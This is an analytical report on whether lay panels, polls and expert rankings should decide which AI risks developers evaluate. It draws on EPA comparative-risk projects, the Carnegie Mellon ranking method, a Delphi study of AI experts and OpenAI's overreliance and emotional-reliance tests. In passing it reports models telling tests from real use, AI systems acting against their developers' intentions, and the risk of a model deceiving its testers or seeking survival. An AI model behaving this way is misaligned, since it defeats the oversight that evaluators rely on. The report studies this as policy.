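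Counting whole benchmarks avoids some of these problems, but it gives a widely used test the same weight as a forgotten one. Two tests of similar risks may also produce different results. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models on four benchmarks for AI agents (systems that take actions as well as produce text). The benchmarks agreed only weakly on which models were safest, scoring 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Some disagreement was to be expected because the benchmarks covered three types of risk. Still, even when a panel gets a risk onto an agenda, much depends on which test someone then chooses.

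### Technical reasons and value choices

There are good technical reasons to concentrate on a few severe risks and to let experts lead. Aviation became safer partly by learning from accidents, but nobody could rely on that method for an engineered pandemic. Testing for such risks requires specialised knowledge, and publishing the details could help an attacker. The tests are also easy to get wrong. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability. According to Bengio and colleagues, expert testing led several companies to release models with extra safeguards in 2025, because it could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A lay panel could not have run those tests, and they might have been neglected if the agenda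 had followed public attention from month to month.

The technical case does not settle every choice. OpenAI and Meta stand out in Stelling and colleagues' study of frameworks because they publish criteria for including a risk. The study lists these criteria as plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. It is mostly for experts to judge whether a harm is plausible, measurable or "net new", meaning that AI makes possible something that existing tools do not. Severity is partly a matter of values, because someone has to compare deaths with lost jobs or damaged childhoods. The last criterion favours sudden or permanent harms over slow ones that people could in theory reverse. This is defensible, since slow harms leave time to react, but users who suffer them in the meantime might reasonably object.

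A reason that seems technical can still involve a value choice. Cohere, a Canadian developer, excluded nuclear risks and the risk of AI acting autonomously because the methods for researching them were immature. That is true of parts of the field, but weak evidence could equally be a reason to fund better tests. The choice between excluding a risk and funding better tests depends on who should bear the risk while the evidence is poor.

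A calculation by Yu and colleagues helps to separate the two kinds of judgement. They estimate how often a model fails in real use by multiplying its failure rate in tests by how common such requests are:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxic content. In a collection of real conversations, self-harm accounted for 0.05% of requests and hate or toxic content for 0.14%. The formula gives about 1 failure in 91,000 requests for self-harm and 1 in 15,000 for hate, so hate failures are about six times as frequent. Experts can improve these estimates, but more data cannot establish how much worse one kind of failure is than the other. Anyone who considers a self-harm failure more than six times as bad as a hate failure should still give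 self-harm priority. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks in the review distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those included a principled reason for their scale.

Experts also make value choices when they divide up the work. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition left them out to focus on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues explain that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies, including a United Nations panel, cover the broader concerns. The narrower focus does not imply that discrimination matters less, but if every influential group of experts makes the same choice, people affected by the omitted harms will have fewer tests to rely on.

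### What else moves an agenda

A panel would compete with much stronger influences, such as incidents, which can change priorities within weeks. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that after a wave of incidents in which AI systems acted against their developers' intentions, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training to improve safety. Apollo Research used an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to argue for testing earlier in development.

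Lawsuits make it expensive to ignore a harm, and they draw attention to individual users whom a framework for catastrophes may overlook. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI decided to test routinely for emotional reliance on chatbots after a family sued it over a teenager's suicide. Legislation can require a company to consider a risk it would rather leave out, as the EU code does with manipulation. Governments can also influence what companies evaluate through agreements with them. Anthropic linked its new evaluators partly to a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

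Competition between AI companies can raise or lower standards. Altman promised embedded evaluators in response to Anthropic's pledge to do the same, so rivalry probably improved outside scrutiny. But Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. They also point out that xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework but removed them from the final version.

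These forces would make a panel's additional influence very hard to identify. Suppose a citizens' assembly had met in June 2026 and recommended that outsiders test AI models during development. Two leading companies would have adopted a version of its proposal by the end of November, but incidents, rivalry between the companies and White House pressure would explain this just as well as the assembly's influence.

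## Can lay people rank risks well enough to guide testing?

Lay people can rank risks consistently if they have clear briefing material and several hours for discussion. Their rankings are a good guide to which harms they mind most, but not to how likely a rare catastrophe is, which experts also disagree about. American environmental agencies began comparing very different risks in the 1980s, and their experience suggests that even a careful ranking rarely leads agencies to move money out of an existing programme.

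### The ranking that started it

In 1986 Lee Thomas, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), asked his staff to compare the risks from the problems the agency dealt with. About 75 of them assessed 31 sources of pollution and published their conclusions in February 1987 as *Unfinished Business*. Richard Minard, who directed a later project in Vermont, says in Resources' *Comparative Risk and the States* (1996) that the problems the staff considered most serious, such as indoor air pollution, radon and global warming, were generally not budget priorities.

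The agency's programmes were closer to public opinion. According to Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, a newsletter that summarised the report, polls showed high concern about chemical waste and accidents at chemical plants but low concern about indoor air pollution and global warming.

This match does not prove that public opinion set the budget. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, pointed out that a dozen or so separate laws governed the agency's work and left it little freedom to set priorities across different problems. Spending can also make a problem look less serious, because a successful clean-up programme reduces the remaining risk. Similarly, an AI risk may seem low because developers already test for it and guard against it.

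The EPA's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, followed up the 1987 report with *Reducing Risk* (1990). According to *Resources*, the board endorsed the approach but wanted lay people to take part, because comparing different kinds of illness is partly subjective. The EPA largely ignored this advice at the national level, but many states followed it.

### What the state projects changed

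By 1997, states, cities and tribes had started or finished 39 "comparative risk" projects. A project typically listed about two dozen environmental problems, spent at least six months gathering data, ranked the problems and drew up an action plan.

In Vermont, a committee of volunteers held eleven public forums and received more than 400 survey replies about what people found objectionable in each problem. It turned the answers into seven criteria for judging harm to the quality of life, including fairness, peace of mind and the interests of future generations. Committees elsewhere were less like lay panels. The encyclopedia entry *Comparative Risk* describes Washington state's "public" committee as 34 prominent legislators, representatives and interest groups. Maine's committee came from industry, environmental groups, community groups and government. A subcommittee there spent six months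 designing a ranking procedure, and the members overhauled it within three hours of starting to use it.

The clearest results were new programmes. Debra Gutenson, in *Comparative Risk* (1997), reports that Hawaii set up its first indoor air programme because its project had ranked indoor air pollution a high risk. Vermont's health department also started one. Popular demand probably didn't prompt these programmes, since the public had shown little concern about indoor air pollution in the 1987 polls. However, the EPA's findings could have prompted both without any state project. Washington's Clean Air Act of 1991, which Gutenson also lists, is weaker evidence because Congress had overhauled the federal Clean Air Act the year before.

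Existing budgets were harder to change. Ken Jones, in *Can Comparative Risk Be Used to Develop Better Environmental Decisions?* (1997), wrote that agency leaders in Washington state and Seattle had used their political capital to adjust priorities after a project. Even there, money did not move from low risks to high ones. Later in the article, Jones wrote that there were numerous examples of such a shift, but most of those he gave were new activities, such as $500,000 for environmental education in Ohio. These examples show that a ranking can attract new money, which is easier than taking money from a programme that already has staff and supporters. According to Resources, Washington's Department of Ecology used what it had learned to decide where to make cuts, which is the closest any of these projects came to changing an existing allocation.

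At the EPA itself, the share of the proposed budget going to higher-risk problems rose from 18% in 1993 to about 30% in 1994. The rankings may not explain this increase, because a new president took office between the two proposals. Gutenson, who worked at the EPA, also wrote that the agency had no overriding process for setting priorities.

Jones explains why so many projects did not affect budgets. Their organisers planned to follow the ranking with a study of the cost and feasibility of reducing each risk, but did this less rigorously than the ranking. Officials therefore knew which problems were worst but not where an extra dollar would do the most good, and legislatures continued to set budgets in the usual way.

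Taking part seemed to change how people saw the risks. The Vermont committee's ranking differed noticeably from the results of a poll of the state's residents. Its members were volunteers, so they may have differed from other residents from the start, but interviews with participants in other states suggested that the shift was typical. Jones doubted that people who saw only the finished ranking would change their minds. An evaluator who published a panel's ranking of AI risks should therefore not expect public opinion to shift to match it.

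### The Carnegie Mellon method

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University thought that the early projects had paid too little attention to how people ranked the risks. Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck (2000), in *2000 Progress Report*, accepted that this was not a serious problem where the main aim was to get people talking. But they argued that a regulator who wanted to use a ranking in decisions would need a tested procedure. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, set one out. In its full form it works as follows:

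1. Experts define the risks and sort them into categories.
2. They choose the attributes on which the risks differ, such as average deaths per year, the largest number of deaths in one event, and how far people can control their own exposure.
3. They write a summary sheet for each risk in a standard format, including the range of uncertainty.
4. Each participant reads the sheets and ranks the risks privately.
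5. Each participant then ranks the attributes by importance, and the organisers calculate the order of risks that this implies. Participants whose two lists differ consider why, and may revise their ranking.
6. The group discusses the risks and agrees on a joint ranking.
7. Each participant makes a final private ranking, which can depart from the group's.

Comparing the two lists in step 5 is the most distinctive part of the procedure. A participant may rank terrorism first but also say that average deaths matter most, though the sheets show that influenza kills far more people. The participant then has to decide whether the first ranking was a mistake or whether something else about terrorism matters, such as the intention behind it.

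Because experts choose the risks and attributes, the method is better for weighing known risks than for finding new ones.

### What the experiments found

In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001) tested the method by having 218 risk managers rank 22 health and safety risks to students at a fictional middle school. Because the participants were professionals, the experiment could not show how well lay people would rank risks. In *Ecological Risk Ranking*, Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2004) then asked 23 lay people to rank ten hazards in a fictional Midwestern county, including hazards to the environment.

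In both experiments, participants' direct rankings were reasonably consistent with those calculated from their views on attributes, which suggests that they had fairly stable reasons for their choices. Participants were also satisfied with the procedure, and the lay participants supported using it in real decisions. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* reports similar results from China.

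Agreement rose in every study. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of participants' rankings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The homeland security figures are for three separate groups of lay people.

| Participants | What they ranked | First ranking | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 218 risk managers | Risks at an invented school | 0.59 | 0.86 |
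| 23 lay people | Hazards in an invented county | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| 26 lay people | Homeland security hazards | 0.15 to 0.44 | 0.54 to 0.77 |
| Participants in China | Environmental hazards | 0.29 | 0.70 |

People can come to agree more without ranking risks more accurately. Willis and colleagues suggested that the material and discussion may have corrected misconceptions and helped people clarify their values. Participants may also have deferred to the group. In a regression on the county study, the group's ranking had a weight of 0.84 in predicting a person's final ranking, while the person's own first ranking had a weight of 0.17. The same pattern would appear if the group had persuaded people with good arguments, so the figures cannot show whether people learned or conformed. A comparison group that read the sheets without discussing them would help distinguish the two.

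The homeland security study used real hazards and had 26 participants, mostly recruited through online advertisements, who were each paid $100 for five to six hours in Pittsburgh or Santa Monica in late 2012. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019), from the research organisation RAND, compared a deliberative ranking with a nationally representative survey and found that the deliberative ranking was better informed and showed less evidence of bias. This is the most direct evidence that deliberation improves on quick opinion. But volunteers willing to spend most of a day discussing disasters may differ from a national sample in ways besides having deliberated, which could explain part of the gap.

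None of these experiments tested how a ranking would fare when money depended on it. Participants ranked risks at an invented school, so nobody's job depended on where asbestos ranked, and no company lobbied them. People are also more easily satisfied with a group decision that has no consequences. When the US Department of Homeland Security had to compare real threats, its analysts considered the method but did not adopt it as it stood. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* explains that an order alone does not show how large each risk is. The third risk on a list could be almost as bad as the first or a thousand times smaller, and those cases call for very different budgets.

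### How AI experts rank the risks

The largest comparable exercise on AI used only experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had 272 participants from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran monthly from September to November 2025.

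The participants considered 24 risks. For each one in their own field, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to things like democracy and privacy. These were the five most severe risks if companies and governments took no additional measures:

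| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

The severity scores are nearly tied, so the order within the top five means very little. Different experts also rated different risks, with 34 to 163 rating each one, and specialists may be especially worried about their own field. The participants put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Even assuming practical, cost-effective precautions, they put it at 5% or more for all 24. These estimates are too similar to help an evaluator much in choosing between tests.

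Self-selection probably raised the estimates, because people who volunteer to assess AI risks may be more worried than their colleagues. Of the 826 invited experts whose responses the researchers could track, 163 took part. Others joined through professional networks or a public form that allowed self-nomination. Saeri and colleagues also point out that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. About 79% of the participants came from Europe or North America.

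The scale involved value judgements. Taken literally, a threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion equates one death with $100,000, far less than the millions of dollars at which American regulators value a life. The researchers acknowledged that their thresholds might not be equivalent and asked how many deaths should count the same as systematic voter suppression, a question that experts on AI have no special authority to answer.

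### Would the public choose differently?

The study did not survey the public, so it cannot show how lay people would rank the same risks. A fair comparison would give lay people the same 24 descriptions and time to study them. A quick poll does not provide that comparison, and neither does the public ranking of AI risks made for OpenAI in 2023.

The Delphi study shows that even experts' rankings can depend heavily on the procedure. Participants rated the severity of risks in their own fields, and all of them also picked the three risks that concerned them most from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, and power centralisation second, with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came 8th of 24 by level of concern but only 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts were reacting to prominent risks outside their own fields, or cared about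 something that the severity scale did not capture. The same explanations could apply if a poll found that the public was more worried about overreliance than its severity rating implies, so such a result would not show that the public had misunderstood the risk.

Friedman (2014) provides evidence on what drives such differences. He surveyed 3,000 Americans about 100 life-threatening risks, asking them to compare pairs of risks on nine dimensions. He concluded that their priorities mainly reflected judgements about which victims deserve more protection and where government should intervene, rather than mistakes about the size of the danger. These results may not carry over fully to AI, because the worst AI risks lack the long statistical records that many familiar dangers have, which leaves more room for factual error.

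None of the deliberating lay groups described here ranked AI risks as a whole, so saying that informed lay people would rank them sensibly is an extrapolation. It is reasonable for harms that a summary sheet can describe clearly, such as fraud or emotional dependence on a chatbot. It is much weaker for the risk of a model deceiving its testers, because the sheet would have to explain an unfamiliar mechanism as well as an uncertain probability.

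The public's view is still worth having. The Delphi participants judged AI users and other affected people to be the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but developers and governments to be the most responsible for dealing with them. The people who choose the tests are therefore mostly not the people most exposed to the harm.

### What facts can settle and what they cannot

People can agree on every fact and still rank risks differently. Suppose a panel considers three risks: chatbots give users wrong medical advice, thieves copy a dangerous model, and companies use AI to persuade people without their knowledge. Experts score each risk from 0 to 10 on expected deaths, how hard the harm is to reverse, and how little the victims consented to the risk, and the panel accepts these scores.

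| Risk | Deaths | Irreversibility | Lack of consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical advice | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Theft of a dangerous model | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Covert persuasion | 1 | 3 | 10 |

Medical advice causes the most deaths in this example, but a developer can correct the model, and users chose to ask it. Nobody can recall a stolen model once copies have spread. To get a total, each member multiplies every score by the weight they give that attribute and adds the results:

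total = (weight of deaths × deaths) + (weight of irreversibility × irreversibility) + (weight of consent × lack of consent)

The next table shows the totals when one attribute has 80% of the weight and the other two have 10% each.

| Risk | Mostly deaths | Mostly irreversibility | Mostly consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical advice | **7.6** | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Theft of a dangerous model | 5.6 | **9.1** | 6.3 |
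| Covert persuasion | 2.1 | 3.5 | **8.4** |

With the same scores, each risk ranks first under one set of weights. More research on deaths would not resolve a disagreement between a panel member who cares mostly about deaths and one who cares mostly about consent.

Facts can settle other disagreements. Suppose a large study finds far fewer deaths from medical advice, and medical advice's score for deaths falls from 9 to 4. For members who care mostly about deaths, its total drops to 3.6, and model theft moves into first place. Members who care mostly about consent still rank covert persuasion first.

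The panel may not need to agree on exact weights either. With the original scores, and the remaining weight split equally between irreversibility and consent, medical advice ranks first only if deaths get more than 60% of the weight. Below that, theft ranks first. Panel members who give deaths anywhere from 20% to 50% of the weight could therefore agree on the top priority while still disagreeing about values.

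In practice the experts' scores would also be uncertain. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which seven cybersecurity experts saw tasks of increasing difficulty from a hacking benchmark and estimated how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with a model that could solve each one. The starting figure without AI was 25%. The estimates averaged 30% to 35% for the models of the time, which newer ones have long since overtaken, and 40% to 65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Individual experts differed widely, and the researchers excluded two who had misread the question. Better tests, unlike a lay panel's vote, could narrow this kind of disagreement.

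### Do lay people overlook unfamiliar catastrophes?

A common objection to lay panels is that they would favour harms people can easily picture, such as scams, and neglect catastrophes that have never happened. The polls from the 1980s support this objection, because they showed little public concern about global warming when EPA staff already ranked it among the most serious problems.

Deliberation produced a different result in the homeland security workshops. More than seven years before Covid-19, participants ranked pandemic influenza first and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure last. These hazards would also come first and last if ranked by the expected deaths on the participants' summary sheets. Lay people can therefore rank a rare disaster high. But people had lived through an influenza pandemic only three years earlier, so this is a weak test of how they rank new risks.

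A terrorist nuclear bomb is a closer parallel to the worst AI risks, because it has never happened and could kill enormous numbers of people. The three groups ranked it first, third and sixth out of ten. Nobody overlooked it, but participants disagreed about how likely it was. Some argued that no terrorist had ever used such a weapon, while others thought that advancing technology would eventually make it possible. The summary sheets gave it the widest uncertainty range of any hazard.

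Experts have similar trouble with such risks. The risk managers in the school experiment were less consistent and agreed less on highly uncertain risks. The AI experts in the Delphi study disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes. The objection is therefore right about quick polls. Once people have read a good summary, though, the main difficulty is that nobody knows the probabilities. A developer could not rely on a single panel's ranking of a catastrophic risk, because another group with the same material might place it five positions lower.

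Given this uncertainty, how evaluators should respond to a low rank depends on the panel's reason for it. An evaluator can reasonably test less for a risk that the panel ranks low because the harm would be minor. But if the panel ranks a risk low because a catastrophe seems unlikely, cutting the tests could remove the evidence that would show whether the panel was right. Tests are most valuable where the answer is uncertain and could change a decision, such as whether to release a model. Panel members should therefore rate each harm's severity and likelihood separately.

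## Have public panels and polls on AI changed what gets tested?

None of the public exercises described here has been shown to add a risk to an AI developer's tests, although one aimed to do so. In 2023, 1,000 Americans ranked their worries about AI in a survey whose results OpenAI had committed to hearing, and overreliance came first. OpenAI agreed that the problem needed better evaluation. Two years later it began testing routinely for a related risk, but probably not because of the survey. Public input has had a clearer effect on how developers want their models to behave.

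### A survey meant to choose tests

The Collective Intelligence Project, which Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang founded in 2023 to bring public input into technology, ran the survey. It asked Americans which risks from large language models, the systems behind chatbots, they most wanted measured and reduced. The project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) gives three reasons for concentrating on evaluations. First, a request for a test is specific enough for a company to act on. Second, a developer can build several tests, such as one for manipulation and one for bias if people worry about both. Third, policymakers had little information about how the models behaved, and they needed it before they could make good decisions about anything else.

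The organisers did not expect the public to design the tests. *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023) reports Siddarth's view that nobody can simply ask people which evaluations they would build. Huang added that the public's worries should count but that experts know what is plausible to evaluate. This division of labour is sensible, though it gives experts considerable freedom to interpret those worries.

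As a committed audience, OpenAI agreed to respond to the results and attend a roundtable with participants, but not to build any test. The organisers described the likely effect more ambitiously, telling potential participants that the process would inform decisions at leading AI laboratories. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* also states that the results "will be used to inform model evaluations and release criteria".

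The wiki-survey ran for two weeks in June 2023, with participants who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. Participants chose between pairs of statements, each completing a sentence about making AI safe for the public. The organisers wrote 92 statements to start the voting, covering kinds of harm, the people affected, and who should measure and reduce the risks. Participants added another 44, making 136 in all.

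Pairwise voting is not deliberation, so the results cannot show what informed lay people would have wanted OpenAI to test.

### What the scores mean

The survey software, All Our Ideas, scores each statement from 0 to 100 according to its wins and losses. A score of 67 means, roughly, that the statement would win two out of three contests against randomly chosen rivals. It does not mean that 67% of people agreed with the statement. Every contest has a loser, so the average statement would win only about half the time even if participants found all 136 equally worrying. These were the five highest scores:

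| Statement, in brief | Score |
|---|---|
| People fully understand AI; relying too much on something they don't understand is a huge concern | 67 |
| There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
| AI has controls for checking facts, detecting hate speech and violence, and refusing harmful questions | 64 |
| People use AI to help others and not to hurt them | 64 |
| Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and its developers are transparent | 63 |

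Participants wrote all five, although they wrote just under a third of the statements overall. If authorship had made no difference, the chance of this would have been about 0.3%. The organisers' list may have missed what people cared about most, or participants may have written broader statements, which are easier to prefer. Almost anyone would choose "AI should help people" over a narrow concern about copyright, but a developer cannot build a test from a statement that broad.

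The winning statement has a similar problem because it combines two ideas. People could vote for it because they wanted better public education about AI or because they wanted chatbots that encourage less dependence, and the vote cannot show how many held each view. The case for testing overreliance therefore depends partly on what a much smaller group said at the roundtable.

The organisers also sorted the statements into 15 categories and compared the categories' average scores. The top three were oversight, understanding and governance, which all concern how people should handle risks. The highest-scoring type of risk was misuse, which included scams, disinformation and weapons. Poor accuracy came next, followed by "advanced AI", such as systems that take over or develop survival instincts.

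Advanced AI ranked above discrimination and above social and economic effects such as lost jobs. This is some evidence that even a quick poll won't necessarily rank unfamiliar catastrophes last. However, the averages depend on how each statement was worded, and the organisers had written two-thirds of the statements.

The preference for governance did not fit well with an exercise about evaluations. The organisers acknowledged that the main concerns went beyond what evaluations could cover, and suggested that assessors could address many of them better by examining a company's internal policies than by testing its model. They proposed a new kind of evaluation in only one of their six recommendations. In the others, they asked companies to monitor models after release, show that they enforced their usage rules, share data on how people used the models, and explain the technology better. They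 also asked companies and governments to create more opportunities for public input.

Moderation narrowed the choice further. Before the survey began, the organisers decided to remove duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, as well as anything they could not act on, such as a statement that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". A developer could hardly turn that statement into a test. But without it, people who wanted to stop AI could only choose between ways of managing it, so the survey cannot show how many people wanted to stop it.

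### The roundtable and OpenAI's reply

Six participants then joined a roundtable with OpenAI. The organisers had contacted the first few people who volunteered and spoken to each for 15 to 30 minutes to check they were serious and available. The six were therefore keen volunteers rather than a representative sample, but they could explain their worries in a way the voting did not allow.

One woman who used ChatGPT every day compared it to satellite navigation, which has left people less able to find their own way. She feared that AI would weaken critical thinking in the same way and thought it was already happening to her. Another participant worried that governments would come to rely on AI because it made better decisions, and that people would lose control of their lives as a result.

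The organisers used these discussions to define overreliance as people taking less part in decisions, accepting a model's answers uncritically, or neglecting other sources of information. They suggested measuring how often people believe misinformation from a chatbot compared with the same misinformation from a person. They also recommended long-term studies of whether users lose skills. Such tests have to observe people as well as models, so they are slower and more expensive than asking a model a list of questions.

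In a reply printed in the report, OpenAI noted that it had already discussed overreliance in the system card for GPT-4, a document describing the model's risks. It published the card in March 2023, three months before the survey. OpenAI agreed that there was "a need for more thorough evaluation" of the problem. It also mentioned its work on AI literacy and ten teams it was funding to try out democratic methods. It said it was committed to research in line with the recommendations, but did not name a test, a budget or a date.

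OpenAI had therefore taken note of the survey and responded to it, as promised. But the system card shows that the company already knew about the risk of overreliance, so the survey could at most have led it to give that risk more priority.

### From overreliance to emotional reliance

The clearest later change to OpenAI's tests came in October 2025. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. Those tests already covered suicide and self-harm.

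OpenAI's emotional reliance test uses more than 1,000 difficult conversations in which users may be growing attached to the chatbot at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. A second AI model grades whether each reply breaks OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the August version of the model scored 0.507, meaning that about half its replies were acceptable. The version released on 3 October scored 0.976.

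These scores are a poor guide to ordinary conversations, because OpenAI deliberately chose cases its existing models handled badly. It estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. LLMBase's *OpenAI GPT-5.1 System Card Addendum Expands Mental Health and Emotional Reliance Evaluations* (2025) reports that OpenAI used such evaluations again for GPT-5.1 in November.

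However, the 2023 survey's organisers did not define overreliance as emotional reliance. A user can believe every wrong answer from a chatbot without feeling attached to it. The new test does not directly measure any of the three things in the organisers' definition. It also covers only the model's replies, so it cannot show whether people become more dependent over several months.

OpenAI's other published results do not fill this gap. The same addendum reports that the model's rate of made-up answers on a set of factual questions rose from 0.49 in August to 0.52 in October. Overreliance is more dangerous when a model is often wrong, but this rate does not measure how many users believed the wrong answers or checked them elsewhere. The outside assessments that OpenAI announced in November 2026 also address a problem other than overreliance.

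### Why did OpenAI add the test?

The order of events helps to separate the possible causes.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI discusses overreliance in GPT-4's system card |
| June 2023 | Survey participants rank a statement about understanding and overreliance first |
| October 2023 | OpenAI agrees that overreliance needs more thorough evaluation |
| Early August 2025 | OpenAI launches GPT-5 and says it is working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress |
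| Late August 2025 | A California couple sue OpenAI over their son's suicide |
| October 2025 | OpenAI adds emotional reliance to its standard tests |

OpenAI's tests look much more like a response to users in distress than a response to the survey. They covered emotional attachment, psychosis and mania, and OpenAI credited more than 170 mental health experts with helping to improve the model's responses. If the survey had been an important cause, OpenAI would probably have tested first for uncritical trust in a model's answers, and sooner than two years after the report.

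OpenAI did not mention a public panel when it announced the change. This is only weak evidence that the survey had no influence, because companies do not list everything that affects a decision. But OpenAI had a reason to mention public input if it had mattered, and had publicised a different public exercise two months earlier.

The lawsuit is a more plausible influence. HODL FM's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT's mental health safeguards* mentions it in connection with the October changes. But OpenAI had said it was developing benchmarks for emotional distress before the couple sued, so the lawsuit cannot have started that work. It may have made the work more urgent or helped turn a research project into a routine test.

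OpenAI's own research and problems in real use are the best-supported explanation for its emotional reliance tests. The company said its definition of emotional reliance built on its earlier work, and it chose test cases where its models were already giving poor responses. The survey may have made some staff more alert to dependence on AI, but to show even that, researchers would need planning documents from late 2023 that cite the survey, or confirmation from someone who worked on the tests.

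Participants had nevertheless raised the general problem of dependence more than two years before OpenAI added its emotional reliance test. A company that acted on such worries early might learn about a harm before it led to a lawsuit. But OpenAI already had its own warning in the GPT-4 system card, so a lack of information probably did not cause the delay.

### Exercises that changed how models behave

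The Collective Intelligence Project's other pilots in 2023 covered policy and AI behaviour. One was about how Taiwan's government should respond to generative AI, and another was about how Creative Commons, which provides licences for sharing creative work, should respond to the use of that work in AI training. A third, with Anthropic, was about which principles an AI system should follow.

In the Anthropic project, about a thousand Americans helped write a constitution, a set of principles for training a model. According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), Huang and Siddarth ran the stage that collected public input, with help from Anthropic, while others trained the models and evaluated the results, including the models' political ideologies. Researchers therefore chose how to test the model, although the public had chosen its principles.

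The public's constitution was an experiment, but Anthropic used part of it in a product. When the company released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had added a principle from this research encouraging respect for disability rights. This is better evidence of additional influence than any change in testing described here, because the principle was new to the constitution and Anthropic itself attributed it to the exercise. Still, it was a single principle, and Anthropic has since rewritten the constitution. In the acknowledgements of the January 2026 version, *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank Anthropic staff and external reviewers but do not mention a public panel.

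OpenAI has made a similar effort with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. In early 2025, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported pilot studies with around 1,000 people, which the company said had informed some of its changes. OpenAI gave a larger account that August in *Collective alignment* (2025).

For the August exercise, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might disagree, and explained each ranking. Participants did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same replies according to the Spec.

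People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, which probably overstates how well the Spec matched their views. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had previously been trained on human preference data, so its rankings may have matched participants' views for reasons unrelated to the Spec. The main disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

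OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, drafted new rules and checked whether they would bring the Spec closer to participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, which an AI model then compared with participants' explanations. OpenAI's internal reviewers decided what to adopt. Participants never saw the final proposals, so they could not say whether OpenAI had understood their views.

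LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists some of the results. OpenAI clarified that its models could produce political content for a broad or unspecified audience. It declined to allow more political content tailored to particular people because that risked targeting individuals on a large scale. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI put off that change until it had done more research and product development.

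Participants therefore had the most influence where OpenAI saw little risk in agreeing with them. OpenAI's caution was reasonable, because the survey's design led people to judge each reply separately, without considering what might happen if millions of users asked for the same thing. A lay deliberative panel could have heard the argument about mass persuasion, and might then have changed its mind or still disagreed with the company. OpenAI concluded that it needed methods that gave people more context and more time to deliberate.

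One result is closer to safety testing. A researcher inferred from participants' responses that they would value a model that recognised indirect signs of suicidal intent. In October, OpenAI said it had updated the Model Spec to make some of its aims more explicit, including closer attention to such signs. This is uptake in the sense used here, but OpenAI called these aims longstanding and was already testing for suicide and self-harm. The August exercise may have reinforced the decision, but there is little reason to think OpenAI would have decided differently without it.

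Changing a principle is easier than adding a test. A company can change a principle by adding a sentence to a document, and the public's preference may already be close to the wording it needs. To add a test, someone has to define the harm, collect cases, grade the results and decide what to do if the model fails.

Changes to principles can still affect testing indirectly. OpenAI uses a set of difficult prompts to check how well its models follow the Model Spec, so a new rule can change which replies count as failures. But redefining a failure within existing tests is a smaller change than getting a company to investigate a risk it had ignored. OpenAI was still investing in public input of this kind in 2026, according to its *Our approach to the Model Spec*.

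### Panels without a company sponsor

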